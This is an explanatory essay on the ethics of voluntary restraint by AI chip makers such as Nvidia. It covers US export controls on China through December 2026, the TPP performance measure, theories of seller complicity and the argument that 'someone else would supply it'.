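# Should AI chip makers limit what they sell? Responsibility and restraint among sellers of dual-use technology

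## Background: AI chips, their buyers and what a seller can restrain

AI chip makers design and sell the processors that developers use to train and run large AI models. The largest is Nvidia, an American company, and its main American rival is AMD. Hospitals, banks, police forces and weapons laboratories can all use the same chips, and a seller can rarely tell from an order which of them will use a particular chip. Governments, especially the US government, forbid some sales. The law does not settle whether chip makers should go further, by limiting performance or refusing buyers, to avoid contributing to an arms race. Nvidia's sales to China have been the main case since 2022.

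### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), used to train and run large AI models. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which requires thousands of small calculations that can be done at the same time. The same hardware suits neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. A network consists largely of tables of numbers, and running it means repeatedly multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the start of modern deep learning to 2010–2012, when researchers began to train networks on GPUs.

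During training, a developer adjusts the network's numbers until it performs well, which for a large model takes thousands of chips working as one cluster. In deployment, the finished model answers users, often with many copies running at once. The same chip can do either job, so a seller can infer little about a buyer's plans from the chip's model number and more from the quantity ordered.

AI developers need computing power, or "compute", as well as data, algorithms and skilled people. The general performance of large models improves predictably as developers apply more compute, and hardware is much easier to withhold than the other ingredients. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy a dataset or a trained model. They add that officials can measure compute easily, that big clusters are hard to hide, and that a few companies dominate the key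 steps of production. But they also note that some specialised systems, possibly including military ones, need little compute, and that better algorithms get more out of hardware a buyer already owns. A chip seller therefore has most influence over the largest general-purpose models, and probably not much over the targeting software in a small drone.

### From the designer to the end user

Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no chip factories. They lay out the circuits, write the supporting software and decide which versions to offer in which markets. A designer knows its own orders and direct customers. It can slow a chip down, refuse a customer, or build in features that report on the chip after it is sold. Most of the argument about restraint concerns designers because no other company in the supply chain can do all of this.

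A foundry manufactures the chip, and for most advanced AI chips that foundry is TSMC, in Taiwan. The foundry sees the design and the quantity, and it can decline to work for a particular designer, but it has no say over who buys the finished product. To print the finest circuit patterns, foundries need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle. These companies know which designers order from them and can refuse to supply a designer, such as a Chinese company trying to build a substitute for Nvidia's products.

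Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro mount the chips in machines, which they sell directly or through distributors. They usually know the delivery address and can refuse a sale, but the customer may be a middleman and the paperwork can be misleading. Burke and Benson's timeline of chip controls for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus quotes Nvidia's annual report for fiscal year 2025, in which customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. Nvidia explained that customers centralise their invoicing there. This practice is lawful and common, but it makes it harder to spot diversion, which is the movement of a product to a user or place that its authorisation does not cover.

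Many AI chips go to cloud companies, which keep the servers and rent out their use. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. A cloud company knows who holds each account and how much computing the account uses, and it can cut a customer off at any time. A company that has sold a chip outright normally can't stop the buyer from using it. Renting also lets people use chips remotely, so an exporter may not know who is using a chip even when it stays where it was sent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some Chinese firms have gained access to advanced computing through data centres in other countries.

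A chip's end user is the party that uses it, which may not be the party that bought it. Only the end user knows for certain what the chip is for, and they have good reason to hide a purpose the seller might object to.

### Dual-use goods, export controls and licences

Dual-use technology means goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. An export control is a law that forbids certain exports or requires a government licence for them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the controls on AI chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies these controls on the grounds that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance.

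A licence is the government's permission for a particular export. An exporter's chances of getting one depend on the review policy. The Bureau starts by assuming it will refuse an application under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each application on its merits under "case-by-case review". Officials can open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

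The legal idea of an end user has widened as chip rental has spread. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell certain chips to China must list remote end users, including people who rent the chips over the internet, if they or their parent companies are in China or seven other places.

### How US rules measure a chip

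The rules need a number that marks off the chips they cover. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

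Nvidia rates its A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which makes 156 MacTOPS. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The 2023 rule controls any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more, so the A100 is just above the threshold. The A100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its score stays the same because the bit length is halved. When a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. The score is based on the maker's advertised top speed, which customers seldom reach.

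If the rules used only a TPP threshold, a maker could avoid them by selling many small chips in place of one big one. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's main circuitry in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is at least 5.92, which at that TPP means an area of about 270 square millimetres or less. A second tier of controls covers some chips that are slower or less dense.

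TPP does not measure how quickly memory feeds the processor or how quickly chips exchange data with one another, both of which matter a great deal in a large cluster. Later rules have filled part of this gap. The January 2026 policy lets exporters seek case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. That TPP ceiling is more than four times the 2023 threshold for requiring a licence.

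### US controls on AI chips, 2022 to December 2026

The entries up to May 2025 follow Burke and Benson unless they name another source.

- August 2022: The government stops Nvidia from exporting its A100 and H100 chips to China without a licence. Nvidia warns investors that up to $400 million of expected quarterly sales are in doubt.
- October 2022: The Bureau issues general rules on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Nvidia designs slower versions for China, the A800 and H800.
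- October 2023: The Bureau adopts the TPP and density thresholds described above and drops the speed of chip-to-chip links as a test. The A800 and H800 now need licences too.
- December 2024: New rules restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory to China.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which would cap chip exports to most countries outside a group of 18 allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also uses it to control the weights (the learned numbers) of certain advanced AI models. In May the Trump administration abandons the rule, days before it was due to take effect.
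- April 2025: The government requires licences for the H20, a later Nvidia chip for China. Nvidia expects charges of $5.5 billion. In July it announces that the government will grant H20 licences after all.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that the United States will allow sales to China of the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The government is to receive a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
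- January 2026: The Bureau moves the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: A rule takes effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.
- December 2026: Congress considers stricter limits in its annual defence bill.

That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A senior House Republican released the text on 8 December 2026, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within the week. The bill would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, make businesses track their chips, and press allied countries to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a National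 Security Council official under President Biden, told them that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, to China for 18 months. The bill was not yet law on 8 December, but it seems likely to pass, since Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

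### Arms races between states and between companies

An arms race is a contest in which each side builds up capability mainly because its rival does. Scholars of international relations explain this pattern through the security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. Suppose two countries, A and B, want only to be safe. No higher authority guarantees their safety, so A buys weapons to defend itself. B sees the weapons but cannot be sure they are for defence, so it buys weapons too. A takes this as proof that it was right to worry and buys more. Both countries end up poorer and no safer.

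Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI chips fit the second condition well, because a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show whether the chips inside are being used to design drugs or missiles.

Because the definition says "mainly", it excludes a Chinese retailer that buys chips to recommend products to shoppers. The retailer would still want the chips if the American armed forces did not exist, so its order is not a move in a race, even if an American general sees it as one.

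Officials describe AI as a race between the United States and China. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China wants AI models to help it surpass American military capabilities, and it cited a US statute under which national security requires American leadership in technology. Chinese planners could cite the same passage as a reason to speed up their own work.

AI companies also race, but for customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have reason to release a model early for fear that a competitor will do so first, and they stand to lose a market if they fall behind. Unlike states, they have governments above them that could order all the companies in a country to slow down together.

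A chip seller that turns away Chinese buyers may slow the race between states but speed up the race among American developers, by leaving more chips for them to buy. Supply is limited enough for this to happen. Under its January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. That requirement would have little point unless both groups of buyers were competing for the same scarce production.

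### What a seller can hold back

Voluntary restraint is a seller's decision to supply less, or to fewer buyers, than the law allows. A maker can impose a capability limit, which is a deliberate reduction in what a product can do. It can also practise sales restraint, which means refusing, rationing or attaching conditions to sales to certain buyers. Some of those conditions bind the buyer long after delivery, and they need separate treatment because someone has to keep checking them. When the law requires any of these measures, taking them is compliance rather than voluntary restraint.

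| What the seller does | Obeying the law | Going further than the law |
|---|---|---|
| Limits performance | Slowing a chip until it meets the export rules, as Nvidia did with the A800 | Slowing a chip that the maker could lawfully sell at full speed |
| Limits sales | Refusing a buyer after the government denies a licence; keeping shipments of a chip to China within half of its US volume, as the January 2026 policy requires | Refusing a lawful buyer; setting a lower ceiling; not applying for a licence that the government would probably grant |
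| Attaches lasting conditions | Selling to a Chinese data centre only if it screens its remote users, as the January 2026 policy requires | Asking the same of buyers elsewhere; forbidding resale; inspecting the site; requiring the chip to report its location |

Nvidia built the A800 to keep selling in China within the export rules. It told Reuters that the chip met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". A company that wanted to hold back for reasons of conscience might build much the same chip.

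Not every lost sale reflects a decision to hold back. One commenter on the 2022 rules told the Bureau of Industry and Security that smaller firms, unsure what the text meant, would "over-comply" and restrict legitimate exports. The Bureau rejected the complaint that only a handful of experts could follow the rules, but it simplified them. A firm that over-complies supplies less than the law allows because it is confused or cautious, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what deliberate restraint can achieve.

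What counts as voluntary restraint also changes with the law. If Nvidia had declined to ship A100s to a Chinese cloud company in July 2022, that would have been voluntary. By September, the law required it to refuse unless it had a licence.

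## Deciding how far a seller answers for what buyers do

Selling an A100 to a Chinese cloud company was legal in July 2022, but a seller can be partly responsible for what a buyer does even when the sale is lawful. The degree of responsibility depends partly on whether the product helped the buyer do wrong and on what the seller knew or could have foreseen. It also depends on how directly the sale led to the harm, because other people's decisions may come in between. The product's specialisation matters too, because a missile guidance computer has far fewer innocent uses than a general-purpose processor.

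### How a seller contributes to another's wrong

Lawyers distinguish a principal, who commits a wrong, from an accomplice, who helps or encourages it. The legal philosopher John Gardner argued in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that both make a difference to the world, but that an accomplice does so through the principal. Someone who pays a hitman causes a death, yet the hitman is the killer. Calling the client the killer instead would treat the hitman as a tool and not as a person who answers for his own act. Similarly, when police use a chip to track down dissidents, the police are the persecutors and the chip maker is at most an accomplice.

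Gardner thinks that someone who tries to help a wrongdoer contributes to the wrong only if the wrongdoer actually uses the help. If a friend lends a burglar tools that the burglar never uses, the friend has tried to help and failed. If the burglar does use them, the friend has contributed to the burglary, even if the burglar could have got in without them. Similarly, a chip sold to a weapons laboratory contributes nothing while it sits unopened in a storeroom, but it does contribute if it helps to train a targeting model, even if the laboratory could have bought a similar chip from another company.

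Gardner therefore rejects the simplest version of the inconsequence argument, which claims that a sale does no harm because the buyer would get the goods elsewhere. In his view, each arms dealer must justify his own deals. A dealer can cite the competitors' deals he prevented in his defence only if he traded in order to prevent them, which arms dealers seldom do.

The same reasoning applies to other benefits that a seller might cite. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that chip sales to China keep developers there working with American technology. Nvidia can offer that benefit as a justification only if it is the reason for the sales, and others can then judge whether it is good enough. If Nvidia sells for the revenue, the benefit is a side effect and does not justify the sales.

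Causal contribution alone would implicate too many people, including the electricity company and the builders of the data centre. Gardner sets aside intention and knowledge but explains why closeness matters. He thinks everyone has reason to prevent wrongdoing, whoever commits it, but it often makes sense for people to concentrate on their own wrongs because they are usually better placed to prevent those. If he is right, distance matters mainly as a sign of how much the seller could have done. A chip designer may be several steps away from a weapon and still be able to do something that nobody nearer can, such as slowing down every chip in a product line.

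Sellers have more responsibility for how buyers use specialised products, because they can more easily infer what the buyer intends and can refuse the sale without blocking many other uses. A missile guidance computer has an obvious purpose, whereas a seller can infer much less from an order for AI chips, and refusing that order may also hold up medical research. But makers of general-purpose products still have some responsibility. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' 2022 note, *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, counts suppliers of dual-use products, including cloud services and operating systems, as part of the arms sector. It recommends that companies match the depth of their checks to their place in the supply chain and to the risk of abuse.

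### The scale in the UN Guiding Principles

The main international standard for companies is the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published in 2011. It is not a treaty, though several countries have written parts of it into law. Under Principle 13, companies must avoid "causing or contributing to adverse human rights impacts" through their own activities. They must also try to prevent or reduce harms that are "directly linked" to their products through business relationships, even if they did not contribute to those harms. John Ruggie (2016), who wrote the Principles, explained that causing harm, contributing to it and being directly linked to it each carry a different responsibility.

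A company causes a harm when its own activities do the damage, as when a chip factory poisons its workers. It contributes when it helps another party do the damage, for instance by tuning chips for a police system that it knows officers use against dissidents. It is directly linked to a harm when its product plays a part through a business relationship but the company itself has not contributed. A chip maker that took reasonable precautions might still be in this position if a server company resold the chips to the same police force.

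Debevoise & Enodo (2017), a law firm and a human rights consultancy, set out what each level demands:

- **Cause:** The company must stop the harm, prevent it from recurring and provide a remedy.
- **Contribute:** The company must do the same to the extent of its contribution, and use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains.
- **Directly linked:** The company must use its leverage, or try to gain some, but does not owe a remedy.

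A chip maker that has contributed to an abuse may have to compensate victims. If it is only linked to the abuse, it has to use its leverage, meaning its ability to change its customer's behaviour, for example by threatening to withhold the next shipment.

The Guiding Principles use "contribute" more narrowly than Gardner's essay, which counts any effective help as a contribution. Under the Principles, a company whose product helps someone do harm may be only "directly linked" to that harm, without having contributed to it.

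In *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a draft guide for investors, the legal scholar Tara Van Ho (2026) treats the levels as a continuum. A company's place on it depends first on how much power it has over the harm and whether it can end the harm, or its own part in it, without anyone's permission. In doubtful cases, its place also depends on how severe and predictable the harm was and what the company did to prevent it. That place can change, because a company that learns a customer is abusing its products and does nothing may come to owe a remedy that it did not owe at first.

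Van Ho argues that a seller should respond to any credible allegation, such as one from a UN investigator or a reputable newspaper, without waiting for proof beyond reasonable doubt. It might then limit further supplies, or write contracts that make buyers pay heavily for misuse. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) extends the duty to design and engineering, so a chip maker should consider what it builds as well as whom it supplies.

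Neither framework fits an arms race neatly. For Gardner, an accomplice needs a principal who does wrong, but two countries that arm out of fear of each other may both be acting reasonably. The Guiding Principles are about human rights, and a government violates nobody's rights by buying a fast computer. Van Ho partly solves this by treating conduct as harmful in itself if it makes war more likely. In one of Van Ho's examples, a country invades a neighbour in 2014, a company sells it a part for its warships in 2017, and the country invades another neighbour in 2022. The sale was already harmful in 2017 because it made the next invasion more likely. A chip seller could be responsible for contributing to an arms race in the same way, but a war would be much harder to foresee from an order for processors than from an order for warship parts.

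### Three sales of the same chip

Suppose that a chip maker receives three orders, each for 2,000 identical chips and each lawful.

When a military laboratory wants chips for designing weapons, the seller knows the purpose and its product will help directly. But designing weapons is not always wrong, so the seller has to consider the government behind the laboratory. If that government uses its weapons lawfully and in self-defence, the seller may not be contributing to any wrong. If it has recently invaded a neighbour or shot protesters, further harm is both severe and predictable, and a seller that delivers the chips anyway probably contributes to it. The seller could attach conditions, but a weapons laboratory is unlikely to let a foreign supplier inspect its work, so refusal may be the only precaution that works. The chip maker still answers for less than a company that builds a missile's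 guidance computer, because researchers, weapons factories and commanders all make decisions after the chips arrive.

A buyer doing military work may not call itself a military laboratory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, public documents show that Chinese universities with close ties to the country's arms industry acquired servers containing A100s, although Huang has said that China's armed forces will avoid American chips, just as the Pentagon avoids Chinese ones. A seller that has seen those documents can no longer treat every university as a civilian buyer.

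**A consumer internet firm** wants chips to recommend products and answer customers' questions. Most foreseeable uses are harmless, so the seller has nothing to answer for at the outset. The seller could become directly linked to a harm if the firm passed its models or spare computing power to the security services. In a similar case, Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese military used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and that Nvidia denied having helped DeepSeek to train them more efficiently. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so an army can use them without placing an order or asking permission. A later military use therefore doesn't prove that the chip seller should have refused the developer. But if there were a credible report that the internet firm builds surveillance tools for the police, the seller would have to use its leverage, perhaps by making the next shipment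 depend on the firm giving up that work.

A cloud company that buys AI chips will rent them to tenants the chip maker cannot identify. Van Ho excuses a seller's ignorance only if no reasonable check would have revealed the problem, and gives the example of a theft as elaborate as the one in the film *Ocean's Eleven*. Chinese firms are known to rent advanced chips in other countries, so a chip maker can predict that some tenants will be customers it would not supply directly.

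Van Ho expects chip makers to prevent diversion because they are often the "lowest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. When the chip maker doesn't know who a cloud company's tenants are, that party is more likely to be the cloud company, which can see who holds each account and close it. The chip maker's job is then to choose cloud companies that screen their tenants and to require the screening by contract. If it does this, it will probably be at most directly linked to a tenant's abuses. It moves closer to contributing to them if it supplies a cloud company that won't explain its screening.

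### The buyer's right to security

Defence exporters face the same charge, and their products usually cause the harm much more directly. One of their answers is that buyers have a right to defend themselves. The political philosopher James Christensen gives a careful version of this argument in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression*. In Christensen's view, everyone has a right to physical safety, so states have a duty to protect their citizens. They can't do this without weapons, because worldwide disarmament is out of reach and any state could secretly rearm. Some states can't make adequate weapons themselves and have to import them. If they may buy weapons, someone must be allowed to sell to them. Christensen also permits sales to states that could make their own weapons but would do better to buy them and use their resources elsewhere.

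The argument applies even more easily to AI chips, because they have so many peaceful uses. But Christensen also derives limits from the same right to safety. He argues that sellers should not supply weapons that kill indiscriminately, such as landmines and nerve gas. They also should not arm governments that attack other countries or oppress their own people, because doing so makes them complicit in those governments' crimes. He writes mainly about states, but he thinks his reasons apply to arms companies as well.

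Some governments arm oppressive regimes on the grounds that this makes their own citizens safer. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States sold more weapons to countries it considered useful against terrorism, including Uzbekistan, where the State Department itself reported systematic torture. Christensen thinks anyone who defends such sales must show that they improve security at home and that no acceptable alternative would work. They must also show that citizens are owed the improvement, since citizens have a right to adequate security, not to as much as possible. Even then, a government may protect its citizens only by permissible means, just as a mother may not kill a stranger to obtain a heart for her dying child.

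Huang's defence of selling to China is similar, because he argues that the sales help to keep the United States ahead. He therefore has to show that the gain is real and that the United States could not get it in a less risky way. Christensen's last requirement is harder to apply, because selling chips to an online shop is much less directly connected to oppression than selling equipment to a torturer. Christensen lists four ways in which arms sales support oppression. They provide the tools of violence, strengthen the government against its opponents at home, strengthen it against outsiders who might intervene, and show that it can ignore basic rights and still find trading partners. A chip sale to an online shop does only the last of these, unless the state takes over the chips or their output.

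Christensen recognises exceptions. In *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*, published in The Conversation, he cites American arms deliveries to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, which helped the Red Army resist an even more oppressive enemy. He adds that such situations are rare, and that a government should compare arms sales with other kinds of help it could give.

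The right to security is less helpful when the worry is an arms race. Each side can invoke it, and each purchase may give the other side grounds to buy more. If Christensen's distinction between adequate and maximal security also applies to what a state buys for itself, it suggests that a seller could supply enough for defence and refuse anything more. But nobody knows how many AI chips make a country adequately secure, and the number depends partly on how many its rival has.

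### Whether a licence settles the matter

Exporters also point out that governments license their sales. According to the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, many arms companies argue that their home government's approval takes care of their own duty to assess the risks. The argument is reasonable up to a point. Governments have intelligence services and embassies, and they can be voted out. A company that overrules its government begins to conduct its own foreign policy. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, also raises the question of whether company boards could realistically get an assurance that a buyer will never use their products to commit war crimes.

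However, an ordinary licence permits a sale without requiring it, so the company can still decline and must justify its decision. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights takes this view because, under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility does not depend on whether its government meets its own obligations. Van Ho makes an exception when the home government compels a company to supply.

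There are also practical reasons to doubt that a licence shows a sale to be harmless. The Working Group notes that many export laws forbid a sale only when there is a "clear" or "overriding" risk of serious violations. Officials can accept that a buyer is committing abuses and still decide that these particular goods carry no such risk, and they may do so to protect jobs or please an ally. Outsiders often cannot challenge these decisions in court. A French appeals court treated licensing as a part of foreign policy that judges may not review, and Dutch and Spanish courts ruled that human rights groups had no standing to sue. British and Belgian courts have let such groups bring cases, with mixed results.

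Recent chip licences give further reason for caution. The US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. The chip had not changed, so Nvidia could learn something about American policy from the reversal but very little about its customers. The government's 25% fee on H200 sales also gives it a direct financial reason to approve them.

Among the licence conditions of January 2026, the requirement to screen remote users addresses misuse, but the requirement not to delay American orders is there to protect American customers. It has no bearing on whether a Chinese buyer will abuse anyone's rights. A seller should therefore treat a licence as evidence only on the points that officials examined, and do its own checks on the rest. Many chip sales need no licence, so sellers can't use one as a defence in those cases.

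Companies in other heavily regulated industries already accept a responsibility separate from complying with regulations. The Working Group cites pharmaceutical companies, and notes that the US State Department has written human rights guidance for exporters of surveillance technology to use alongside export controls. Few defence companies have gone as far. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, says in its human rights report that it pays particular attention to possible violations, but in the same sentence it relies on obeying trade and export regulations.

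Van Ho could not name one company in the arms trade that meets its responsibilities. That may show how badly the industry behaves, but it also leaves chip makers with no example to follow. Van Ho is willing to reconsider the advice on licences in 2031 if governments publish their criteria and reasons and consistently meet their own human rights obligations.

### Comparing a chip with a nuclear weapon

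In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, compared selling AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and then boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. He was attacking the argument that the United States wins whenever other countries build on its technology. He thinks that chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity. He expects developers to build extremely capable systems in that time, and he fears that the Chinese government would use them for surveillance and conquest.

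Huang called the comparison "lunacy" when Patel put it to him, and said the same logic would apply to memory chips and even electricity. At Stanford University, according to Tom's Hardware, he said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family but would not recommend an atomic bomb to anyone. Most of those billion people presumably own graphics cards for games, not the data-centre processors that Amodei wants to keep from China. One reader commented under the article that a single GPU is more like 0.001% of an atomic bomb factory. The figure is made up, but the reader is right that quantity matters.

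Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, compared chips to enriched uranium instead. Anthropic had just announced an AI model that could find serious flaws in every major operating system, and Patel argued that more chips would let a country train such models sooner and run more copies of them. He said a chip "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang replied that chips are not enriched uranium and that China can make its own chips.

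Both chief executives have a commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia earns money from the sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the chips. It is more useful to compare the products themselves:

| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Enriched uranium | AI chip | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To destroy, or to threaten destruction | To fuel reactors or, when highly enriched, to make bombs | To do arithmetic quickly, mostly for businesses | To power almost anything |
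| Generality | One use | A few uses | A very wide range of uses | Almost unlimited uses |
| Controllability | Few states can make one; a seller could not control it after delivery | Few states can enrich it; inspectors can measure the quantity and grade | Few companies make the best ones; a seller loses most control after a sale, but a cloud company can cut off a tenant | Suppliers can cut it off, but most countries can generate their own |
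| Lethality | Kills directly and on a vast scale | Kills few people unless someone builds a weapon | Kills nobody by itself, but can help people to design weapons, choose targets or run surveillance | Rarely kills, but every modern army depends on it |

AI chips differ from nuclear weapons in purpose, generality and lethality, so the comparison between them fails. It also doesn't fit Amodei's position, because he wants democracies to use AI for their defence, whereas governments do not normally sell nuclear weapons even to their friends. But part of his argument does not depend on the comparison. If a sale of any product does enormous harm, the seller's market share does not make up for it. Huang does not answer that point when he talks about his family.

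Uranium is a closer match because it is a scarce ingredient with both peaceful and military uses. But inspectors can tell a great deal from its grade, since power stations mostly use low-enriched uranium and bombs need highly enriched uranium. Chips have no equivalent grade. A chip's TPP score measures its speed, and equally fast chips can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. The uranium comparison therefore overstates how much a seller can learn from the product.

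Electricity is like AI chips in having many uses, but its sellers have far less control over who gets it. An American company that refused to supply China with electricity would have no effect, whereas a few companies control the supply of the most advanced chips.

Another reader of Tom's Hardware suggested a comparison with the Cray supercomputers of the 1970s and 1980s, which is the best fit. They were scarce, general-purpose machines, and the United States restricted their export partly because they could help a country design nuclear weapons. Huang has come close to this view of AI. TechSpot reports he compared the AI race with the Cold War and the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs.

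A supercomputer seller has to ask who the buyer is and how much computing power it wants. Christensen's discussion of arming rebels against an oppressive government gives the seller a reason to consider how it supplies that power, too. He warns that a group may behave well when it receives weapons but attack civilians later, when the supplier can no longer take the weapons back. He imagines weapons with a remote self-destruct mechanism as a solution. Chip buyers can also change for the worse, but a supplier that rents out its chips can cut off their access. A seller that is unsure about a buyer therefore has a reason to rent rather than sell, provided that someone is checking what the customer does with the chips.

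## Testing the claim that another supplier would fill the gap

A seller may accept some responsibility for what its buyers do and still think it pointless to refuse them, because someone else would supply them. Politicians have long defended arms sales on these grounds. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, as saying in 2002 that if the country closed its defence industry, "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". After Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called its British origin "a rather immaterial point", since the police could have bought the gas from the United States. Huang's remark that China can make its own chips suggests that it would be just as pointless for Nvidia to refuse to sell there.

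### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the inconsequence argument has two premises and a conclusion, with one step in between:

1. If this seller refuses, the buyer will get equivalent goods elsewhere.
2. So the sale leaves nobody worse off than a refusal would.
3. A sale that leaves nobody worse off than a refusal would is permissible.
4. So the sale is permissible.

People who use the argument usually state step 1, a factual premise about markets, but leave step 3, a moral premise, unstated.

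Christensen points out in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that the existence of other suppliers isn't enough to show that one would fill the gap. The seller also has to know how much the buyer wants and when, how much the other suppliers can deliver by then, whether their governments might block the sale, and what they charge. Price matters because a cheaper sale can make a difference even when a rival is ready to supply the same product. If Britain sells weapons to Bahrain more cheaply than the United States would, Bahrain has money left over and may spend it on more weapons.

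Christensen also distinguishes between claiming after a sale that it made no difference and claiming beforehand that it probably won't. The first claim would excuse a seller who had every reason to think it was the only source and later learned that a competitor happened to have stock. Christensen thinks the seller should go by the evidence available before the sale, and should start by presuming that selling to an oppressive government will make a difference. Buyers usually choose a supplier because it is better or cheaper than the others, so it is up to the seller to show that this buyer had no such reason.

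### Whether a sale that changes nothing can be wrong

The moral premise appeals most to consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. Many other philosophers reject it. Christensen cites a case from Victor Tadros in which a soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a visitor some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager will die either way, but Tadros thinks the visitor would surely be wrong to accept. The comparison with arms sales is imperfect, because the visitor intends the death and an exporter usually only foresees harm. Christensen also sketches an objection that does not depend on intention, which is that the exporter treats the victims' plight as a chance to make money and does nothing to relieve it, unlike a funeral director, who profits from misfortune but also helps.

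Jonathan Glover, a British philosopher, defended the consequentialist view that an act is not wrong if the total outcome really would be the same without it. He did so in a 1975 paper that later appeared in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His examples include British arms for South Africa and a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover admits that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, since somebody else can always be found to do the work. But he doesn't think absolute prohibitions are a good answer, because nobody has explained which acts they should cover.

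Glover replies that the outcome is seldom the same once side effects are counted. A scientist who turns down the job can do useful research instead, which the person who takes it might never have done. The refusal may also make colleagues think less of such work, while a scientist who accepts will look like a hypocrite when criticising others. Similarly, a chip maker can sell the chips it withholds from one customer to another, and other companies may notice its refusal. Glover observes that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell would have had far more influence than one by an obscure researcher. By the same reasoning, a refusal by Nvidia would probably have more influence than one by a little-known chip maker.

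Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When a small political party loses votes, more of its supporters conclude that it can't win, so it loses more. Spirals can count for or against a refusal to sell. One chip maker's restraint might encourage another's, but it might also push Chinese developers towards Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Every developer who writes software for Huawei's chips makes them more attractive to the next.

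The consequentialist defence of selling is strongest when the seller would do better than its replacement. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) compares a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week with a replacement who would save nine, so the doctor's real contribution is one life a week. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a petrochemical company adds little pollution if someone equally capable would otherwise do the job. MacAskill concludes that it is often better to take a lucrative but controversial job, such as one in the arms industry, and give away much of the salary than to do harmless work for less pay. He does not extend the argument to hit men or child traffickers.

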